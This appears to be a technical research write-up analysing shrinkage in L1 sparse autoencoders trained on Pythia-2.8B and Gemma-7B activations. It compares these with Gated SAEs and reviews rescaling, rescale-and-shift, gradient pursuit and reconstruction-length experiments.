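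| Pythia-2.8B | Residual | 4 | 3 | 15.9 | 96.3% | 0.966 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Residual | 12 | 3 | 25.1 | 64.3% | 0.960 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Residual | 28 | 2 | 21.0 | 20.2% | 0.916 |
| Pythia-2.8B | MLP | 4 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 95.6% | 0.954 |
| Pythia-2.8B | MLP | 12 | 3 | 77.8 | 99.6% | 0.932 |
| Pythia-2.8B | MLP | 28 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 94.3% | 0.920 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Attention | 4 | 8 | 17.6 | 94.3% | 0.827 |
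| Pythia-2.8B | Attention | 12 | 3 | 75.0 | 73.0% | 0.848 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Attention | 28 | 6 | 20.6 | 64.8% | 0.771 |
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 6 | 1 | 19.0 | 5.1% | 1.606 |
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 20 | 1.5 | 50.3 | 9.5% | 2.179 |
| Gemma-7B | MLP | 27 | 1 | 20.5 | 1.7% | 1.002 |

### Penalty strength

A stronger penalty usually means more shrinkage. In Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, cutting the coefficient from $12\times10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$ raises γ from 0.773 to 0.874 and L0 from 10 to 46. In the attention outputs of the same layer, γ rises from 0.715 at an L0 of 11 to 0.895 at an L0 of 330. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same trend in SAEs trained on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model.

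Shrinkage falls more slowly than the penalty does. At layer 20 of the residual stream, the reconstructions need stretching by 29% at the stronger setting and by 14% at the weaker one, so a penalty one third as strong leaves about half of the correction. In the attention outputs, a penalty one ninth as strong leaves about three tenths of it. The formula for a converged SAE explains why. Rearranged to give the necessary stretch, it reads

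$$\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1 = \frac{\lambda_{\text{sum}}}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i(x)}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Weakening the penalty lets more latents fire. The sum of activations then grows faster than the energy of the reconstruction, because many small contributions add more to a sum than to a sum of squares. This offsets part of the reduction in shrinkage from the smaller coefficient.

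Lowering the L1 coefficient sometimes barely reduces shrinkage. For the MLP outputs at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, γ is 0.848 at $\lambda = 8\times10^{-5}$, where 11 latents are active on an average token. At one eighth of that coefficient, 610 are active and γ is 0.858. In the runs between these two, γ is at most 0.901. An L1 SAE with a high L0 can therefore still have substantial shrinkage.

The formula also suggests that typical latents lose much more than γ implies. In the residual-stream SAE with a γ of 0.874, the penalty reduces each latent without interference by 6.1% of the average input length. Such a latent would lose about 61% of its strength if its concept had 10% of the input's length. If an input consisted of 46 equally strong concepts at right angles, each would have about 15% of the input's length and would lose 42% of its strength. The measured shortfall is only 13%. Overlap between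 directions probably reduces the loss, and the decoder bias may hide some of it. It is also likely that a few strong latents, which lose a smaller share of their strength, supply most of the energy.

Small differences in γ may be variation between runs. Two SAEs on Gemma-7B's layer 20 MLP outputs have identical listed settings and γ values of 0.898 and 0.899. Two residual-stream SAEs at layer 13 differ only in learning rate and have γ values of 0.824 and 0.838, although over 95% of the latents were alive in both. Gaps of less than about 0.015 are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, and runs with many dead latents can differ far more.

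### Sites and layers

Attention outputs shrink the most in both models. The cleanest comparison in Gemma-7B is at layer 20, where one SAE at each site has an L0 of about 16. Their γ values are 0.755 for attention, 0.810 for the residual stream and 0.852 for the MLP. At an L0 of around 50, the order is the same but the differences are smaller.

In Pythia-2.8B, among runs with an L0 between 16 and 22, γ is 0.09 to 0.15 lower for attention SAEs than for MLP SAEs in all five layers. Most of these attention SAEs had larger penalty coefficients, which could account for part of the gap. But at layer 12, an attention SAE has a γ of 0.848, while an MLP SAE with the same coefficient, the same number of input dimensions and almost the same L0 has a γ of 0.932, so neither penalty strength nor L0 explains the difference.

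One possible explanation is that attention outputs divide into more concepts of similar strength. The sum of activations would then be larger relative to the energy of the reconstruction, and the same penalty would remove a larger share of it. The decoder bias could also contribute if it hides more of the shrinkage in MLP outputs and the residual stream than in attention outputs. Computing γ with the bias subtracted would distinguish between these explanations.

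The residual stream shrinks more than the MLP outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, but less at layers 4 and 12 of Pythia-2.8B.

Depth has no consistent effect on shrinkage. At $\lambda = 7\times10^{-5}$, γ is 0.720, 0.721 and 0.755 for the Gemma-7B attention SAEs at layers 6, 13 and 20. The similar values at layers 6 and 13 don't show equal shrinkage, because the layer 13 SAE has an L0 of 22.6 and the other two have about 15 or 16. Interpolating between the layer 20 runs gives a γ of about 0.775 at an L0 of 22.6, so layer 13 is lower by about 0.05. The gap between layers 6 and 20 closes as L0 rises, and at an L0 of 50 to 55 their values are 0.846 and 0.841.

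The attention SAEs in Pythia-2.8B with an L0 near 20 have γ values of 0.827, 0.780, 0.813, 0.870 and 0.771 at layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28. The MLP values at similar L0 are 0.954, 0.883, 0.901, 0.971 and 0.920. Layers 4 and 20 have the highest values at both sites, which suggests that γ varies by layer but has no clear trend with depth.

Dividing each layer's norm ratio before Wright and Sharkey's refit by the ratio after it gives a rough estimate of γ for the much smaller Pythia-70m, because refitting removes the overall scale error. The estimates are 0.91 to 0.93 for the first five layers and 0.99 for the last. The true values would be slightly higher, because this method ignores the small improvement in decoder directions. All six SAEs were trained on the residual stream, where γ in Pythia-2.8B is mostly between 0.92 and 0.99.

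The training data or the model being studied can matter as much as the site. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on the residual streams of chess-playing models and 0.80 for those trained on Othello models, and suggests that the models or the data may explain the difference. The discussion does not separate these figures by SAE design, though the study includes ordinary L1 SAEs, Gated SAEs and SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one that penalizes large activations less. P-annealing improved γ about as much as gating did.

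### Runs with γ near or above 1

Of the 88 L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B, 22 have a γ above 1, which should not happen in a converged L1 SAE measured on its training data. The highest value, 2.179, is from a residual-stream SAE at layer 20 with 9.5% of its latents alive. Its reconstructions have a higher squared error than an all-zero output would.

Yet this SAE recovers 96.0% of the language model's loss, slightly more than the 95.3% recovered by a neighbouring run with almost the same L0 and a γ of 0.983. It would probably recover less if its reconstructions were more than twice the best size on ordinary tokens. More likely, a few tokens with very long activation vectors dominate γ.

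A few rare tokens might be enough to raise γ above 1. Suppose an SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens in the right direction but at 88% of their size. One token in a thousand has a vector ten times as long as the others, and the SAE reconstructs it at 4.64 times its proper size. These rare tokens have a tenth as much input energy as all the ordinary ones together, but they raise γ from 0.88 to 2.18 while the ordinary tokens are still 12% too small.

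Dead latents are common in these runs but can't be the whole explanation. An MLP SAE at layer 6 has a γ of 1.189 with 70% of its latents alive, while another SAE with the same coefficient and a different learning rate has a γ of 0.794. In the residual stream at layer 6, seven of the nine L1 SAEs exceed 1. Gated SAEs also have large outliers there, including one with a γ of 2.56, 85% of its latents alive and 99.6% of the loss recovered. Something about the activations at that layer, or how they interact with training, seems to cause these unusual values in both designs.

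At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, γ is between 0.973 and 1.024 for all six MLP SAEs, but fewer than 2% of their latents were alive. The residual-stream SAEs at that layer also mostly have γ near 1, but at most about 3% of their latents were alive, and they recovered only 39% to 62% of the loss. These results don't establish that shrinkage disappears late in the network. The penalty coefficients at these two sites were at most $1.2\times10^{-5}$, so the penalty would have reduced an isolated latent's activation by less than 2% of the average input length. The runs don't show how much shrinkage a healthy SAE with a stronger penalty would have there.

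γ can be near 1 even when all activations have shrunk to zero. Two attention SAEs at layer 27 have an L0 of 0.0 to one decimal place, with γ values of 1.007 and 1.009. When no latents fire, the reconstruction is the decoder bias, and the bias that minimises squared error is the average input. The squared norm of that average equals its mean dot product with the inputs, so γ is exactly 1. Values of γ are also erratic at very low L0. One Pythia-2.8B attention SAE with an L0 of 0.3 has a γ of 0.554, the lowest in the collection, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes γ as unstable when L0 is near zero.

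These anomalies make averages misleading. The 11 L1 SAEs in Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20 have a mean γ of 1.008, which suggests no shrinkage, but the six with at least 88% of their latents alive average 0.826. Across all 88 Gemma-7B runs the mean is 0.944, and across the 27 with at least 90% alive it is 0.826. Neither average is a good estimate for L1 SAEs in general. The full set includes broken runs, and the filtered set over-represents strong penalties because residual-stream SAEs with weak penalties tended to have more dead latents. γ is better quoted with the site, L0 and share of latents alive.

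The Gated SAEs are a much cleaner control in Pythia-2.8B, where all 54 have γ between 0.985 and 1.012. In Gemma-7B, 77 of 88 are within 0.02 of 1, and the six that differ by more than 0.05 are all in the residual stream at layers 6 and 13. The low values in healthy L1 runs are therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of the models or of how Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed γ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says only that gating removes "aggregate reconstruction bias" in the main settings studied, and errors in individual latents may still cancel out.

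### Dictionary width

These runs provide almost no evidence about width. The L1 SAEs have 196,608 latents at most sites and 49,152 at most residual-stream sites in Pythia-2.8B. The Gated SAEs have 131,072 and 32,768 respectively. A passage on training details in the paper reverses the widths, but the main text and results tables both show that the L1 SAEs were 50% wider.

L1 SAEs of different widths were trained at only two sites, both in layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, and their coefficients differ too. In the attention outputs, the SAE with 49,152 latents and $\lambda = 9\times10^{-5}$ has a γ of 0.769, and the SAE with 196,608 latents and $\lambda = 8\times10^{-5}$ has a γ of 0.798. The weaker penalty should itself raise γ somewhat, and the rest of the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

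In the residual stream, the wider SAEs had fewer live latents than the narrower ones. A run with 196,608 latents and an L0 of 49 had 1.06% alive, or about 2,100. A run with 49,152 latents and an L0 of 43 had about 33,600 alive. Their γ values are 0.946 and 0.975, respectively, but the difference isn't evidence of the effect of a larger dictionary, because the wider SAE had far fewer live latents.

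A wider SAE may shrink activations less at the same penalty. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always occur together, each with strength 1. With $\lambda_{\text{sum}} = 0.5$, a narrow SAE with one latent for each concept outputs 0.75 twice, so γ is 0.75. A wider SAE could add a latent for the combination, which has strength 1.414. That latent loses 0.25 only once, so γ is 0.823. The total training loss is also lower, so training would favour this solution. But it uses one active latent instead of two, so comparing the SAEs at equal L0 would mean weakening the wider one's penalty, which changes γ again. Wider SAEs can also pick up weaker concepts, whose activations lose a larger share of their strength. The effect of width may therefore depend on whether the comparison fixes the penalty or L0.

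A proper test needs SAEs that differ only in width. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a suitable set in *SAEBench*, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used the same data in the same order and aimed for the same six L0 values, from 20 to 640, at each width. The set has more than 200 SAEs, including ordinary ReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. SAEs with a sparsity penalty did not always hit their L0 targets exactly, so a comparison would still need to match them by measured L0.

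SAEBench's evaluation code also computes γ, and it excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, which should help if those tokens have extreme norms. But the paper's discussion of width gives no γ values, only other measures such as loss recovered, which generally improved with width. A search of SAEBench and other work from 2025 and 2026 found no matched width sweep of L1 SAEs that reports γ or norm ratios. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark includes L1 SAEs, but only at a width of 4,096 latents. The board-game study used 4,096 and 8,192 latents, but its discussion of γ does not separate the two.

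The numbers needed for a comparison may already be public. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes downloading SAEBench's result files for individual SAEs from Hugging Face. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the page that introduced the benchmark, links to a results browser with separate releases from December 2024 and January 2025. The ReLU training code changed slightly between these releases, so a width comparison should use SAEs from only one release.

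## How much fidelity rescaling recovers

The L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B that kept at least 90% of their latents alive have an average γ of 0.826, so their reconstructions are about 17% smaller than they should be. Rescaling them may still leave most of their squared error, partly for geometric reasons and partly because SAEs have other errors that rescaling can't fix.

### Why a large scale error can cost little squared error

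Multiplying every reconstruction by a factor $s$ moves the mean squared error along a parabola with its lowest point at $s = 1/\gamma$. The SAE as trained sits at $s = 1$. Its height above the lowest point is the error that one overall rescaling removes:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma} - x \right\rVert_2^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right)^2 \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

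The energy on the right is that of the shrunken reconstruction. If the optimally scaled reconstruction has energy $B$, the shrunken one has energy $\gamma^2 B$, and the removable error simplifies to $(1-\gamma)^2 B$. Halving the shortfall $1-\gamma$ therefore divides the removable error by four.

Take an SAE whose reconstructions have an energy of 80 at their best size and leave an error of 20 that no rescaling can touch:

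| γ | Error due to scale | Total error | Share that rescaling removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 27.2 | 26.5% |

The share of error that rescaling removes also depends heavily on how accurate the SAE is apart from shrinkage. With γ at 0.8, rescaling removes 43% of the total error when the energy is 95 and the unavoidable error is 5, but 6% when the energy is 60 and the unavoidable error is 40.

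One overall factor is also the weakest possible correction, and fitting each latent separately can recover more.

### The rescale-and-shift test

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper, asked how much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes simply from having activations of the right size. They ran the test on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L:

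1. Train ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty.
2. Freeze their encoder and decoder directions.
3. Learn a multiplier and an offset for each latent, which change the size of its activation when it fires.
4. Compare loss recovered at equal L0 with the untouched SAEs and with Gated SAEs of the same width.

If $z_i(x)$ is the frozen encoder's reading for latent $i$ before the ReLU, the corrected activation is

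$$\tilde{f}_i(x) = \mathbb{1}[z_i(x) > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i} z_i(x) + t_i\big)$$

The first factor is 1 on tokens where the original latent fires and 0 elsewhere. The multiplier $e^{r_i}$ is always positive, and $t_i$ is the offset. Setting $r_i = 0$ and $t_i = \lambda/2$ restores exactly the amount the penalty subtracts from an isolated latent, which a multiplier alone can only approximate. No latent can fire on a token where it was originally inactive, though a negative offset could reduce a weak activation to zero.

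The correction removed the shrinkage and slightly raised loss recovered, but a significant gap to the Gated SAEs remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that shrinkage explains "only a small part" of the difference. They present the comparison as curves and don't give a percentage for that part.

Comparing SAEs of equal width makes the Gated SAE's lead larger. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train than an L1 SAE of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents in their main comparisons. The same gain from rescaling would be a somewhat larger share of the lead over these wider L1 SAEs.

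The choice of fidelity measure matters less, because at a single site it doesn't change the fraction of a gap that a correction closes. Zero ablation is a lenient baseline, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that replacing activations with their mean would be better justified. Switching to that baseline, or to the raw increase in loss, applies the same linear transformation to every score at the site. If a correction raised loss recovered from 94% to 95% where a Gated SAE scored 98%, it would close a quarter of the gap on any of these measures.

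Comparing the percentage of loss recovered between sites can mislead, because zeroing activations raises the loss by different amounts at different sites. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the attention output raises the language model's loss from 2.5426 to 2.5566, while zeroing the residual stream raises it to 30.3588. One percentage point of loss recovered therefore corresponds to a change in loss of 0.00014 for the attention output and 0.28 for the residual stream, about 2,000 times as much.

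### Giving the same dictionary a better encoder

Rescaling keeps the encoder's choice of latents, even when that choice is poor. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried discarding the encoder and searching for a good set of latents on each input, which they call inference-time optimisation. Their search algorithm, gradient pursuit, starts with no active latents and adds the one whose direction best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed. It then adjusts the activations of all the latents chosen so far to reduce the error, and repeats these steps until it reaches a target number of latents.

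Finding the best set would take too much computation for a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of directions. Gradient pursuit doesn't guarantee the best set, but it is much stronger than an SAE's encoder, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat its score as a practical upper limit for a given dictionary. Because gradient pursuit uses only the decoder, researchers can use it to compare dictionaries without their encoders.

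The Gated SAEs' dictionaries had a small advantage at most target values of L0. More surprisingly, the L1 dictionaries often did better when trained with a weaker penalty, even when the search could activate very few latents. For a target of 10 active latents, a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 beat one from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 10. The best L1 dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20.

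L1 training can find good directions, but apparently not while keeping few latents active. Raising the L1 coefficient to reduce L0 also seems to damage the dictionary. The Gated SAE learned a comparable dictionary with far fewer latents firing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that ordinary SAEs tend to have many very faint activations that inflate L0, so this difference may be somewhat exaggerated.

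The search also measures encoder quality, because any improvement over the SAE's own score comes from better use of the same dictionary. This improvement was smaller for the Gated SAE than for the L1 SAE. Learning a rescale and shift for the L1 SAE did not account for the whole difference, which suggests that its encoder also selected worse latents.

A higher score under gradient pursuit doesn't necessarily mean a better account of the language model. Bricken and colleagues had argued that a powerful search might find features that the model could not extract from its activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left that question open.

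### Whether the rest comes from better directions

Rajamanoharan and colleagues infer from the GELU-1L test that much of the Gated SAE's benefit comes from better encoder and decoder directions. The rescale and shift leave all directions unchanged and can only improve the sizes of active latents. This correction removes shrinkage but recovers little fidelity, so the rest of the gain must come from something else, and better directions are the obvious candidate.

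This conclusion assumes that a multiplier and an offset capture most of the improvement that better activation sizes could give. Gao and colleagues' refinement test supports that assumption, because it fitted the best sizes separately on every input and still closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs. Bal's small artificial model seems to be an exception, but its refined activations could absorb about half of any random error.

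The inference also assumes that the SAEs otherwise differ only in their directions, which is harder to defend because a Gated SAE has a firing threshold too. Its encoder is equivalent to one with a "Jump ReLU", which outputs zero until a latent's reading passes a threshold and then jumps to the threshold value. An ordinary ReLU rises smoothly from zero, so a latent can fire at 0.001. That activation adds almost nothing to the reconstruction but counts as much towards L0 as an activation of 10.

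Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge this objection in the earlier version of the paper, where they say that pruning the weak activations of ordinary SAEs, which is easy to do, might close some of the gap. Pruning would lower L0 with little loss of fidelity, so an L1 SAE would do better in a comparison at equal L0 even with its directions unchanged. The corrected SAEs have the same mathematical form as Gated SAEs, but their latents still activate at the thresholds set by L1 training, so the weak activations remain unless a negative offset removes them.

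Faint activations can also keep the offset from fully correcting shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires equally often at 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5. The 0.1 activation is accidental and should be zero, while the other two come from a concept with strengths of 1 and 3. The best multiplier and offset, 1.17 and 0.125, turn the activations into 0.24, 0.71 and 3.05, which reduces the total squared error from 0.51 to 0.145. Pruning everything below 0.3 and then adding 0.5 to the rest removes the error completely, and the latent also fires a third less often. In such a case, rescaling and shifting without pruning underestimates how much fidelity correct activation sizes would recover.

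Pruning increases the error, though, if a weak activation belongs to a real concept. For example, deleting an activation of 0.1 when the true strength is 0.6 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. A single cutoff for all latents would remove some of these activations along with the accidental ones, so pruning might close less of the gap than the objection implies.

There is separate evidence that directions matter. The gating path of a Gated SAE is trained to reconstruct the input from its penalised outputs, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that this training doesn't change the dictionary. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this training to update the real decoder as well, as one would expect if the penalty harms decoder directions. The evidence on encoder directions is weaker. Performance was slightly worse when the path that estimates sizes had its own directions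 instead of sharing those of the gating path.

The GELU-1L result therefore supports the conclusion that activation sizes explain little of the Gated SAE's advantage there. It doesn't show how much of the remainder comes from the dictionary and how much from choosing better latents. Since the best L1 and Gated dictionaries were comparable under gradient pursuit, the choice of latents may account for much of it. One could test this directly by pruning the L1 SAE's weak activations, refitting the rescale and shift, and measuring L0 again. *Corrected Block Sparse Spectral Optimization* (2026), a paper on sparse components more generally, is a useful model for such comparisons because it matches methods by the number of selected components and keeps selection separate from refitting.

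### Restoring the length of the reconstruction

If shrinkage did harm mainly by making reconstructions too short, rescaling them to the length of the input should bring the language model closer to its normal behaviour. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tried this on 2 million tokens with SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and measured KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move further from the originals.

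| Vector put in place of the original activation | Effect on KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The original, shortened to the length of the reconstruction | Almost none |
| A random vector as far from the original as the reconstruction is | Moderate |
| The SAE reconstruction | Much larger |
| The reconstruction, stretched to the length of the original | Slightly larger still |

Shortening the original vector changed the model's predictions very little, and restoring the reconstruction's length did not help. Gurnee concluded that the damage came from the reconstruction's direction. Length probably had little effect because each later layer of GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before using it, which cancels most of a uniform shortening.

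Stretching an imperfect reconstruction to the full length of the input also makes it longer than the length that minimizes squared error. In the example with an energy of 80 and an unavoidable error of 20, the stretched reconstruction has an error of 21.1, compared with 20.8 if it is left with a γ of 0.9. Gurnee likewise attributes the slightly higher KL divergence after stretching to a larger squared error. Dividing by γ would avoid the overshoot, but the results for the shortened originals suggest it would not help much either.

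The experiment doesn't rule out shrinkage in individual latents as a cause of the damage. Weak concepts lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, so shrinkage changes the reconstruction's direction as well as its length. Suppose two perpendicular concepts have strengths of 1 and 5, and the SAE outputs 0.488 and 4.488. Rescaling their sum to its original length gives 0.551 and 5.069, which leaves the weaker concept at only 55% of its original strength. Scaling each latent separately could correct this error in direction.

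A reader of the post suggested a related explanation. If an SAE learned the right feature directions but output the wrong activations, its errors would fall along the few directions that later layers read. A random error of the same length would spread over many directions that those layers don't use. Gurnee replied that this explanation seemed to predict unusually bad results on nearly every token, whereas many individual reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector and others did far more.

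Length mattered more in SAEs trained on attention outputs. Their reconstructions produced a KL divergence only 0.9 to 1.7 times that from a random vector, compared with 2.2 to 4.5 times in the residual stream, and the change in length accounted for more of the difference. An attention output is one of many vectors added to the residual stream, so shortening it reduces its weight relative to the others, and normalisation cannot undo that. The attention SAEs on Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B also had the most shrinkage, which makes attention outputs the better candidates for rescaling.

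### Why perplexity can improve more than squared error

In Pythia-70m, scale factors alone removed 6% of the squared error but closed 16% of the perplexity gap. Perplexity is exponential in the loss, which explains only part of the difference. With an average SAE perplexity of about 80 and an original perplexity of 38, closing 6% of the loss gap would close about 8% of the perplexity gap.

Squared error also gives most weight to tokens with long activation vectors, while the language model's average loss counts every token equally. If shrinkage is worst on tokens with short vectors, correcting it can improve many predictions while barely changing the total squared error. Layer normalisation strengthens this effect in the residual stream, because it makes an error's size relative to the whole vector matter more than its absolute size.

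The direction of the error can have a similar effect. Shrinkage weakens concepts the SAE has found, and later layers are likely to use at least some of them. Other reconstruction errors may lie partly in directions the model ignores. Suppose shrinkage contributes 1.8 of the 21.8 units of squared error, and the language model is three times as sensitive to this part as to the rest. Correcting the shrinkage then removes 8% of the squared error but 21% of the damage to the model, since $3 \times 1.8 = 5.4$ and $5.4/(5.4 + 20) = 0.21$. Gurnee's comparison with random vectors confirms that errors of the same length can differ greatly in their effects. No published test has separately measured the model's sensitivity to shrinkage errors.

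### Why recoveries of 6% and 91% can both be right

Bal reported that refining activations removed 91.2% of an L1 SAE's error, about fifteen times the reduction that Wright and Sharkey achieved with scale factors. The two corrections have very different amounts of freedom, and published recoveries also differ in what would count as complete success:

| Test | Fitted values | Model | Meaning of 100% | Recovery |
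|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factors, squared error | One per latent | Pythia-70m | No reconstruction error | 6% |
| Scale factors, perplexity | One per latent | Pythia-70m | Perplexity of the unmodified model | 16% |
| Rescale and shift | Two per latent | GELU-1L | Same loss recovered as a Gated SAE | A small part |
| Activation refinement | One per active latent on each input | Artificial, 8 dimensions | No reconstruction error, on the likeliest reading | 91% |

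Scale factors and refinement could give very different results on the same SAE. Suppose one latent's activations are 0.5 too low on average, with a random error of 1 in either direction on top of that. The mean squared error is $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$. If the concept's strength varies widely, even a multiplier and an offset together can remove only about a fifth of this error, because they apply the same correction to all activations of equal size. Refinement can correct each activation separately, so it can remove all of the error if nothing else interferes.

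The number of dimensions widens the difference. Refinement could remove about half of a randomly oriented error in Bal's 8-dimensional model, but only about 3% to 16% of such an error in the Pythia-70m SAEs, which had between 13 and 81 active latents in 512 dimensions.

Bal's TopK SAE improved greatly even though it has no penalty, which suggests that the 91% also includes an unknown amount of ordinary encoder error. The 6% comes almost entirely from the penalty and excludes anything that a single multiplier per latent could not correct.
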